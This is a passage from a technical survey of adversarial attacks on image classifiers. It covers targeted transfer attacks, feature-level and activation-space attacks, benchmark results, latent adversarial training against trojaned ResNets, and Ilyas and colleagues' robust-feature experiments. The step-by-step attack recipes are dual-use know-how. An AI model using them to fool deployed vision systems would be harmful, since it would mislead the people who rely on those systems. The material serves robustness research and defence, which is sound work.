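where ∇Z_t is the gradient of the target's logit and r is the average gradient of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor 1 − p_t makes every entry smaller but changes no signs. Momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, does not restore the effect of this factor, because the attack rescales each gradient to a fixed size before adding it.

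In exact arithmetic, the two losses therefore lead to different steps only because cross-entropy also pushes down the other classes' logits, through r. Rounding can add to the difference when p_t is almost exactly 1. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss also keeps a gradient of −1 at the target's logit until the target leads by κ, but it pushes down the highest other logit too. Zhao and colleagues found that it consistently did worse than the logit loss, so a steady gradient alone is apparently not enough to match the logit loss.

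### More steps and varied pictures

Earlier tests of targeted transfer typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer, as was usual for untargeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues ran up to 300, which took about three seconds per picture. They used 1,000 pictures and an L∞ budget of 16 grey levels, smaller than the average distortion in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the rate at which examples computed on ResNet-50 produced the chosen label on three other networks. (DenseNet-121 is a network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly.)

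| Receiving network | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| VGG-16 | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Inception v3 | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |

At 20 steps the two losses look similar, so a short test would have missed most of the difference.

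All these attacks also used diverse inputs, which means that before computing each gradient, the attack randomly resizes the picture and pads it back to full size. The perturbation then has to push many versions of the picture towards the target label, so it depends less on the details of the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues found that diverse inputs alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum alone made little difference.

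The choice of surrogate mattered as much as the loss. Attacks using the logit loss produced the chosen label only 11.2% of the time when transferred from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, compared with 62.7% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16.

The choice of target also mattered, and the logit loss helped most when the target label was unlikely. When the target was the label ranked last for the clean picture, the logit loss reached 52.8% and cross-entropy 25.1%. When it was the label ranked second, cross-entropy did slightly better, with 89.9% against 83.8%.

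Zhao and colleagues also tried 100 pictures on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels. The target or a label with a similar meaning appeared in the list for 18% of the pictures made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with cross-entropy. Each attack removed the correct label from the list for 51% of the pictures.

### Pushing a middle layer towards the target class

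An attacker can also match features at a middle layer of the surrogate, leaving its final layers out of the objective. In 2019, Inkawhich and colleagues did this using a guide picture from the target class. They reported targeted results more than 30% better than those of competition-winning label attacks. Sabour and colleagues' earlier feature adversaries had rarely produced the guide's label on other networks.

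The method depends on a single, carefully selected guide picture, and its success rate on ImageNet was low. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, therefore replaced the guide with a model of the whole target class. They call the method the Feature Distribution Attack. (Its abbreviation, FDA, is the same as that of Ganeshan and colleagues' Feature Disruptive Attack.)

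For the target "fire truck", the attack works as follows:

1. Choose a middle layer of the surrogate.
2. Run ImageNet's training pictures through the surrogate as far as that layer and collect the activations.
3. Train a small helper network on these activations to estimate the probability that they came from a picture of a fire truck. The helper has two hidden layers of 200 units and one output.
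4. Attach the helper to the surrogate at the chosen layer, in place of the surrogate's remaining layers.
5. Repeatedly alter the photograph to raise the helper's output, using gradients and momentum, while keeping every pixel value within 16 grey levels of the original.
6. Give the altered photograph to the unseen network and check whether the label is "fire truck".

The objective for step 5 is to maximise p(t | φ_k(x + δ)), where t is the target class. A second version adds a reward for moving away from the clean picture's activations:

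maximise p(t | φ_k(x + δ)) + η ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)‖₂ / ‖φ_k(x)‖₂

The first version has a less strict goal than feature matching. The helper must classify the activations as typical of fire trucks, but they don't have to match those of any one fire truck.

The table shows how often each attack produced a target label chosen at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The label attack uses repeated steps with momentum.

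| Surrogate → receiving network | Label attack | Feature Distribution Attack | With the distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | 1.4% | 15.5% | 29.0% |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 18.1% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 12.6% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-19 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 15.9% |

The distance reward almost doubled most of the rates, although its weight η was only a millionth. This is possibly because the helper, like a full classifier, soon assigns the target class a probability close to 1. Its gradient then nearly vanishes, so even a tiny reward can determine the direction of the next step.

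The best layer was usually in the middle of the surrogate network, and it stayed the same regardless of which network was attacked. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that early layers do not yet represent classes, while late layers represent them in ways specific to one network. An attacker could therefore find a good layer using their own networks before attacking one they cannot inspect. However, the attacker needs a separate helper for each target class. VGG-19 was also a poor surrogate even at its best layer, with an average success rate of 2.3% in a test on ten classes.

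*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) extends the attack to several layers at once. When the surrogate and the receiving network had different training data and label sets, the targeted success rate was sometimes ten times that of other transfer attacks.

However, the label attacks in these comparisons were weak. Zhao and colleagues compared the multi-layer attack with their own on pictures that started as random noise, with no limit on the changes. The multi-layer attack produced the target label 48.1% of the time when transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, compared with 54.1% for cross-entropy and 74.2% for the logit loss. They could make the comparison only in this setting because the code for the multi-layer attack was not public. The comparison shows that much of the earlier advantage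 of hidden layers came from label attacks that had not run for long enough, but it doesn't show which attack is better when the changes must be small.

### Weighting features by their importance

Other hidden-layer attacks try to identify the activations that matter most to the correct label and damage those. An influential example is the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), one of the methods that Wang and colleagues review. It is untargeted and has four steps:

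1. Make several copies of the clean photograph and mask random pixels in each.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the activations at a middle layer.
3. Average these gradients to get one weight, w_i, for each activation.
4. Alter the photograph, within the budget, to minimise Σ_i w_i φ_k,i(x + δ), where φ_k,i is activation i at layer k.

Suppose a layer has activations (4, 3, 1) and the weights are (0.5, −0.2, 0), so the weighted sum is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. To lower it, the attack weakens the first activation, strengthens the second and ignores the third. Ganeshan and colleagues' attack would weaken the second as well, because it is above the average activation.

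The gradient for a single picture also reflects peculiarities of the surrogate. These should vary between masked copies of the picture and partly cancel when the gradients are averaged, while the weights for the object remain.

Later methods mainly change how the weights are calculated. BFA (Blackbox Feature-driven Attack) computes them from the partly altered images that an iterative attack produces. The aim is to suppress features that only the surrogate relies on and strengthen those that other networks may share. P2FA (Pixel2Feature Attack) changes the important features directly, several times, and then searches for pixels that would produce the changed features.

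### Untargeted transfer in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses 1,000 pictures, ε = 16/255 and usually ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Untargeted attacks take 10 steps. The table gives the share of altered pictures that each network mislabelled.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
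| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| BFA | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% |
| P2FA | 100.0% | 97.9% | 43.7% |
| L2T | 99.5% | 95.1% | 63.2% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

BFA and P2FA transfer far better than the plain attack, but an attack can transfer well without a hidden-layer objective. L2T ("learn to transform") keeps a label loss and learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations. Among the benchmark's attacks that were computed on a different network, OPS fooled the transformer most often.

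Many recent attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of the picture at every step, so they can take much more computation than a plain attack with the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses.

### Chosen labels in the benchmark

The benchmark ran its targeted attacks for 300 steps. Its only formula for success counts any wrong label, but the tables of targeted results must count only the chosen label. The plain untargeted attack made an adversarially trained network mislabel about 40% of the pictures, while almost every targeted attack had a success rate between 0% and 0.3% against the same network. If any wrong label still counted, the targeted rates should have stayed near 40%.

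OPS is an exception, with a rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained network. Wang and colleagues do not explain this result, so the comparison below leaves OPS out.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| *Everywhere Attack* | 99.8% | 64.2% | 23.0% |
| CFM | 99.1% | 54.2% | 21.6% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
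| FFT | 97.3% | 11.5% | 1.9% |
| Self-universality | 100.0% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| BFA | 24.8% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| ILPD | 14.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

L2T is the best label-based method, although its designers did not make it for targeted attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which was made for targeted attacks, divides the picture into regions and steers each towards the target. L2T beats it on all seven unseen networks that have no defences, although Wang and colleagues call *Everywhere Attack* the state of the art.

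CFM (Clean Feature Mixup) is the best of the feature-based methods. While computing each gradient, it randomly mixes activations from other, unaltered images into the surrogate's hidden layers. The perturbation must keep pushing the image towards the target label despite the mixing. The objective is still the target label, so CFM is not a feature-matching attack. Its success shows that hidden layers can help a label attack even when they are not part of the objective.

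The other feature methods in the table do worse than the plain logit loss on VGG-16 and the transformer. FFT (feature space fine-tuning), which strengthens target-class features at a middle layer and suppresses those of the original class, does worse than the logit loss on all seven unseen networks. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' own conclusion that attacks on intermediate representations consistently transfer chosen labels better than attacks on logits.

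ILPD, which mixes the features of the clean and altered pictures, and BFA both work well as untargeted attacks but almost fail when the attacker needs a particular label. This is probably because their design helps a perturbation damage features that many networks use for the correct class, but does not help it build features of the target class.

The self-universality attack, introduced in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), combines a loss for the target label with a reward for cosine similarity between the features of a cropped patch and those of the whole picture. The paper reports that the reward adds little when combined with the logit loss. The logit loss can keep improving without limit, but cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the logit term comes to dominate.

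Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues reported 62.7% for the logit loss from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, while the benchmark gives 22.8% with the same budget and number of steps. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which were trained with more varied images and are harder to attack. The two tests may also have used different image transformations.

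Methods that train a network in advance to produce the perturbations can do better on some target networks. M3D, the best of these in the benchmark, reached 89.2% on VGG-16 and 32.5% on the transformer.

Adding surrogates does not guarantee transfer to a different kind of network. Wang and colleagues tested Liu and colleagues' averaging method, apparently with four convolutional surrogates, and none of four transformers gave the chosen label more than 0.9% of the time. MBA, which samples many versions of a network with weights near a single trained set, reached 14.8% on ViT.

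L2T still produced the chosen label 86.8% of the time against a defence that first removes noise from the picture with a trained filter. Its rate was only 0.2% against the adversarially trained network and 2.9% against a defence that cleans the picture with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images. The attacks were computed on an undefended surrogate, so an attacker with access to the defence could do better.

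### Later results from 2026

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) encode the photograph with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, use a label loss to change the compressed code, and decode the result into a new picture. The decoder tends to produce smooth changes over large areas. Attacks that alter the pixels directly often produce fine noise, which resizing can damage and which may affect only one kind of network.

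The attack is untargeted. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it made a vision transformer misclassify 71.3% of pictures, compared with 49.5% for BFA and 39.4% for P2FA. P2FA did better on VGG-16, with 98.2% against 92.8%.

Two details weaken the comparison. A penalty enforces the 16/255 limit, so some pixels may exceed it. Shaar and colleagues also left out OPS, which reached 90.6% on the transformer in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. This omission probably matters, because BFA and P2FA scored within about five points of their results in that benchmark.

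In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) drop the small perturbation budget for chosen-label attacks. They use an image generator to place a second, less prominent object, called a carrier, in the background. The attack then alters the whole picture towards the target label, and part of the change that would otherwise distort the main subject falls on the carrier. They report that the chosen label transfers better as the carrier becomes more like the target class, and best when the carrier is an object of that class.

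In that last case, the "wrong" label correctly describes something in the picture. Jiang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the transfer rate, but it applies only if an ideal classifier, one that judged the picture by its real content, would choose the target label. The proof therefore covers pictures for which the target label has become the best single description, not the small, hidden changes that Liu and colleagues' successors have tried to transfer.

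## Changing the activations instead of the image

The attacks described so far change the image, even when their objective is defined on a hidden layer. An activation attack instead adds a perturbation δ to the representation φ_k(x) while the network runs. An attacker who can do this could also overwrite the predicted label, so researchers mostly use activation attacks to study networks or to train them.

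An attacker can choose a goal independently of where to make the change. By changing activations, the attacker can try to produce a chosen label or match the representation of a guide image g. Unless a budget rules out such a large change, matching the guide takes no search, because adding φ_k(g) − φ_k(x) to the activations at layer k gives an exact match.

The edited activations may not correspond to any image. If a layer ends in ReLU and its activations are (1, 4), adding δ = (−2, 0) changes them to (−1, 4), which no image can produce because ReLU never outputs a negative number. When a layer has more activations than the image has colour values, as CaffeNet's Conv2 does, almost none of the possible lists of activations can come from an image.

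### Two networks that compute the same function

In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues argued that activation attacks generally do not transfer between networks, whereas changes to the picture can. Their proof starts from the simplified network described earlier, with output w · φ(x) and H activations. They compare it with a second network whose activations and weights are

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

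Here Q is an invertible matrix, meaning another matrix, Q⁻¹, undoes its effect. The second network holds the same information in different activations, and its weights compensate for the difference.

A change to the picture has the same effect on both networks:

w̃ · φ̃(x + δ) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

A change to the second network's activations gives

w̃ · (φ̃(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · Qδ

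In the first network, the same δ adds w · δ to the output. The effects are therefore equal only if w · Qδ = w · δ. (Gupta and colleagues also state a stricter condition, wᵀQ = wᵀ, but this is necessary only if the effects must be equal for every δ.)

Suppose the first network has activations (2, 1) and weights (3, 4), so its output is 10. If Q is a rotation by 90 degrees, the second network has activations (1, −2) and weights (4, −3), and its output is also 10. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the activations raises the first network's output by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, but changes the second network's output by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

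An attacker who knew Q could instead add Q⁻¹δ, here (0.8, −0.6), to the second network's activations and raise its output by the full 5. Adding δ unchanged fails only because the two networks use their activations differently.

The proof is less informative about changes to the image. It assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so any adversarial image must transfer perfectly between them. Separately trained networks do not compute exactly the same function, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, images made using a single surrogate network hardly ever caused another network to predict the chosen label.

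### The effect of a random rotation

To estimate how much of the effect would carry over, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. With an L2 budget of ε, the best attack on the first network points along its weights:

δ = εw / ‖w‖

This raises the first output by ε‖w‖ and changes the second by ε(w · Qw) / ‖w‖. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the transfer ratio:

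R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. Because Q is random, Qw points in a random direction, and R is distributed like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/H. R therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√H.

For large H the distribution is close to a normal one, whose average absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. With 512 activations,

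average |R| ≈ √(2/π) × 1/√512 = 0.798 × 0.0442 = 0.035

On average, about 3.5% of the original effect carries over, and half the time it moves the output in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues describe the size of the effect as falling exponentially with the number of activations, but by their own formula the average falls only with the square root. Increasing H from 512 to 2,048 halves it to about 1.8%. The chance of keeping any fixed fraction of the effect does fall exponentially. They prove that

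Pr(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

For H = 512, the chance that at least a fifth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is less than 1 in 10,000.

### Ten networks with different random seeds

Gupta and colleagues then tested real classifiers. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each to about 95% accuracy. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training.

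The researchers took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the network assign all of them to one chosen wrong class. They added it either to the images or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They computed perturbations against one, three, five or seven of the networks together, with L∞ budgets from 0.25 to 1, and then tested them on networks they had not used to compute them. They counted an attack as successful only when the network predicted the chosen class.

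The paper presents the success rates as charts and summarises them in words. Perturbations added to the pictures worked as well, or nearly as well, on the other networks as on the ones attacked. Perturbations added to the activations were just as effective on the attacked networks as those added to the pictures, but they transferred little or not at all to other networks, except at layer 1, where some transferred to a limited extent.

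A larger budget made the activation attack stronger on the network it was computed on, but neither that nor attacking more networks together helped it transfer. Both results fit the proof. Doubling δ doubles the effect on both networks, so the ratio stays the same. If each new network has its own random rotation, a perturbation that works on seven networks is still in a random direction for the eighth. By contrast, when changing images, Liu and colleagues got far more chosen labels to transfer by attacking several networks at once.

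Gupta and colleagues suggest that layer 1 is an exception because the networks' representations have diverged less there. Another possible reason is that early convolutional layers preserve the picture's layout in detail. Two networks may use different channels for an edge, but both represent it at the same position, so a perturbation with a suitable shape could keep some of its effect.

The experiment covers one architecture and 20 images from one dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, reports that activation attacks on ImageNet classifiers also fail to transfer, so the result is not limited to CIFAR-10.

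The budgets were also large. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.25 is about eight times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the picture entirely. Perturbations this large could contain visible features of the target class, which any accurate classifier might recognise. This may explain why chosen labels transferred so much better here than in Liu and colleagues' tests, although the networks here were also far more alike and had only ten classes. Perturbations too small to see would make the comparison more informative.

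The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the network gave the chosen label, so their results leave open whether a large change to the activations could make another network give a different wrong label.

### Are real networks rotations of each other?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than random rotations. A rotation usually produces some negative activations, so it cannot describe the relation between two layers that both end in ReLU.

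The units in such layers can be reordered without changing the network's output, as long as their weights move with them. For a random reordering, the average transfer ratio is the square of the average weight divided by the average squared weight. With weights of 3 and 4, this is 12.25/12.5, or 98%, because swapping them changes little. With weights of 3 and −3, it is zero. Whether an activation attack still works after a reordering therefore depends on how much the weights differ, and especially on how far positive and negative weights cancel.

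Other research has found that separately trained networks have much in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposes centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers and is high when pictures with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other. CKA matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same for five ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, the architecture and dataset that Gupta and colleagues used.

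But an activation attack may fail to transfer between two networks even when their CKA is high. CKA depends only on dot products between the representations of different pictures, and a rotation leaves these unchanged. If one network's representations were a random rotation of the other's, the two would have perfect CKA, but hardly any of the attack's effect would carry over.

Model stitching tells us more about how the activations correspond. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) joined the first layers of one CIFAR-10 network to the remaining layers of another and trained a simple connecting layer between them. The combined network's test error was close to that of the originals, wherever the networks were joined. The connecting layer could mix the channels at each position in the image but could not move information between positions. The two representations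 therefore cannot be arbitrary rotations of each other, because an arbitrary rotation would also mix positions.

This makes the proof a simplification but doesn't contradict its main point. The stitched networks worked only after training found a suitable translation between their channels, and an attacker who copies δ unchanged has no such translation. There may also be no single correct translation. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found that, at most layers, a weighted average of two different connecting matrices worked about as well as either matrix.

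### The hidden layers of adversarially trained networks

Activation attacks can also test whether one part of a network is robust. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training uses altered images and does not directly train the upper layers to resist other changes to their input. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues tested those layers by running PGD on the activations entering them.

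Each layer had its own budget, proportional to the largest change that an adversarial picture caused in any activation there, averaged over the test pictures. Under these budgets, the upper layers were much less accurate than the whole network was under attacks on the picture. Accuracy generally fell as the attack moved deeper into the network, then recovered in the last few layers.

An attacker may not be able to do the same damage by changing the image instead of the activations. An adversarial image might change only one activation by the largest amount, while the activation attack can change every activation by that amount, in any combination. In an adversarially trained network, the lower layers may prevent small changes to the image from producing the harmful combinations.

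Kumari and colleagues also tried to use the weakness to attack images. Their latent adversarial attack searches for an image that reproduces a harmful change to the activations. It did about as well as ordinary PGD, reducing accuracy to 47.46% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.41% for ten steps of PGD, and to 90.78% on MNIST, compared with 92.52% for 100 steps. It worked best at the first or second of the layers they tested, although deeper layers were more vulnerable to direct edits. One explanation is that an image within the perturbation budget can produce few of the harmful changes at deeper layers.

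### Latent adversarial training

Kumari and colleagues used the same activation attack to improve the network. Their method, latent adversarial training, starts with an adversarially trained network and continues its training for a few passes through the data. Szegedy and colleagues had tried a similar kind of training in 2014. Each step works as follows:

1. Use PGD to alter a batch of pictures, and compute the network's loss on them.
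2. Run the clean pictures as far as a chosen layer, and set a budget for changes to its activations.
3. Use PGD to find a harmful change to those activations within the budget.
4. Pass the changed activations through the remaining layers and compute the loss.
5. Update the weights to reduce ω × (loss from step 1) + (1 − ω) × (loss from step 4).

On CIFAR-10, the best value of ω was 0.2, which by this formula gives the activation loss four times the weight of the picture loss.

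The table shows accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the image after three kinds of additional training. The perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine.

| Dataset | More adversarial training | With random noise on activations | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
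| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Random noise made little difference, so the gain came from the direction of the changes to the activations. The strength of the activation attack also mattered. With FGSM instead of PGD at the hidden layer, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 reached only 48.83%.

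Accuracy on unaltered pictures was higher than with additional adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (87.80% versus 87.27%) but lower on Restricted ImageNet (89.86% versus 91.83%).

The table shows results for the best layer on each dataset, which may make the method look slightly better than it is. But the exact layer doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers chose one of four layers at random at each step on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 53.50%, similar to the best single layer. Deeper layers gave larger gains up to a point, then smaller ones.

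### Whether the gain survived stronger attacks

Croce and Hein later tested the CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, which reduced its accuracy from the reported 53.04% to 49.12%. Mądry and colleagues' network fell to 44.04%. The advantage over ordinary adversarial training was about 5 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 in the original test. The comparison is rough because the 2019 baseline was a different network from the one Croce and Hein tested.

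The network's accuracy was 58.20% under the black-box Square Attack and 49.15% under the targeted DLR attack. Because the black-box attack was less successful, this comparison gives no sign of gradient masking. The original PGD test had overstated the network's robustness, but most of the improvement was real.

The result is modest by current standards. The leading CIFAR-10 network described earlier scores 73.71% on RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness. That network had far more training data, so the difference doesn't show that latent adversarial training is a worse method.

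*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) later compared the methods on ImageNet. The researchers first gave a ResNet-50 eight trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong label when a trigger appears in the picture. Four triggers were 64 × 64 pixel patches, and four were features that already occurred in some pictures. The researchers then trained the network for one pass through clean data, using adversarial changes to the picture, adversarial changes to the activations, or random changes to the activations. They applied the activation changes just after the last of the network's main blocks.

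They tested the resulting networks on clean pictures, on pictures altered by 18 attack methods not used in training, and on pictures containing the triggers. Latent adversarial training gave the best available trade-offs between accuracy on clean pictures and on each of the other two sets. The experiment supports using the method as a short additional stage of training, but that stage was only a single pass, so the results do not show how the methods would compare if used throughout training.

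## Relabelled training sets

A perturbation that changes a label usually looks like noise to a person. To test whether it is more than that, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained new networks on altered and relabelled pictures. The new networks classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, which they could not have learned to do if the perturbations were only noise that happened to cause errors in one network.

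The researchers used a label attack to make some of these training sets and representation matching to make others.

### Robust and non-robust features

The definitions are for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful if it agrees with the label on average:

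average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

average of [ minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

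For a linear feature f(x) = w · x + b and an L2 budget of ε, the worst perturbation lowers y · f(x) by ε‖w‖₂. Suppose ε = 0.5 and two features each have a usefulness of 0.6, with weight norms of 0.4 and 4. The first keeps a usefulness of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 under attack, so it is robust. The second falls to 0.6 − 2 = −1.4.

Ordinary training favours features that predict the label, whether or not they are robust, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as the shape of an ear if both are predictive. On this view, adversarial examples come partly from the data, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to the linearity of networks.

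### A case with two pixel values

Tanay and Griffin argued that overfitting causes classifiers to give large weights to directions in which images hardly vary. Ilyas and colleagues analysed a case where such a direction carries real information about the label.

Suppose each picture has two values, and the two classes are Gaussian with means (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). The variance is 1 for the first value and 0.001 for the second. The second value differs little between the classes, but it predicts the label better because it varies even less within each class. The most accurate linear classifier weights each value by its mean in the first class divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100.

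With adversarial training under an L2 budget, the classifier behaves as if each variance s were larger:

s_r = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

The number λ gets smaller as the budget grows. The table shows what happens when 1/λ = 0.1.

| Classifier | Weights | Distance from (1, 0.1) to the boundary | Errors on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 and 100 | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.84 and 0.90 | 0.75 | 13.4% |

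The second classifier makes little use of the better feature, so it is much harder to attack but makes more mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues note that robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. For some data, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

### Training on label adversaries

The relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 works as follows:

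1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on the training pictures.
2. For each picture, choose a target class t.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to move the picture towards t, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this is a change of about 2 grey levels per value.
4. Give the altered picture the label t.
5. Train a new network in the ordinary way on these pictures alone.
6. Test it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

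The researchers chose the target class t in two ways. In the random version, every class is equally likely to be the target, whatever the picture shows. In the fixed version, the target is always the next class on the list, so dogs get the label "frog" and frogs get the label "horse". To a person, every image in the fixed training set looks mislabelled.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
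|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The two networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, so the result doesn't depend on peculiarities of the original test pictures. (The Restricted ImageNet figures depend heavily on dogs, which make up 118 of its 203 underlying ImageNet classes.)

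The fixed version is the harder test because the visible content of the pictures misleads the new network. With random targets, that content is uninformative, and the perturbation can make it slightly informative again. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by at most 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature's average agreement with the new labels is zero. Moving every picture towards its new label raises the agreement to 0.1, so a network could learn a robust feature from the altered set. With fixed targets, a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9 after the change, so the agreement is −0.9. A network that learned this feature would classify ordinary cats as dogs and ordinary dogs as cats.

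Ilyas and colleagues also scored the new networks' answers against the shifted labels, where "frog" is the right answer for a dog, to measure how far the networks followed the visible content.

| Network used to make the perturbations | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from an ordinary network, the new network relied more on the faint changes than on the visible content. When they came from an adversarially trained network, it learned the visible content and therefore the wrong labels. With random targets, perturbations from the adversarially trained network still led to an accuracy of 25.2%, which is above chance and may be a sign of the leakage that the fixed version excludes.

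Engstrom and colleagues respond to the objection that the second network simply copies the first through the training pictures. They argue that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment works across different architectures. It could be copying features, which is what they hypothesise. If the perturbations relied on features that were useless on ordinary pictures, a network that copied those features would do badly on ordinary pictures.

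### Shared features and transfer

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that alters those features should affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from this set. The same pattern held when Ilyas and colleagues counted a transfer as successful only if the network predicted the chosen label.

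Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) had earlier reached a similar view in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* by looking for the directions in image space along which a network's class boundaries curve most. Moving a CIFAR-10 picture along one of these directions added a pattern of faint streaks and changed the network's label from "bird" to "frog". Moving along a given direction changed the class scores in much the same way whatever the starting picture. The network also used these directions to classify ordinary pictures, so suppressing its response to them would reduce its accuracy.

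### Training on matched representations

In the second kind of experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built each new training picture by changing an existing one to match a guide picture's features at the last hidden layer. They set no limit on the change and gave the new picture the guide's label. Because they chose the starting picture at random, anything left over from it had no connection with that label.

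They did this once with an adversarially trained network and once with an ordinary one. They then trained a new network on each set without computing any adversarial examples during training. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, with attack budgets measured in the L2 norm.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
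| Adversarial, on original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

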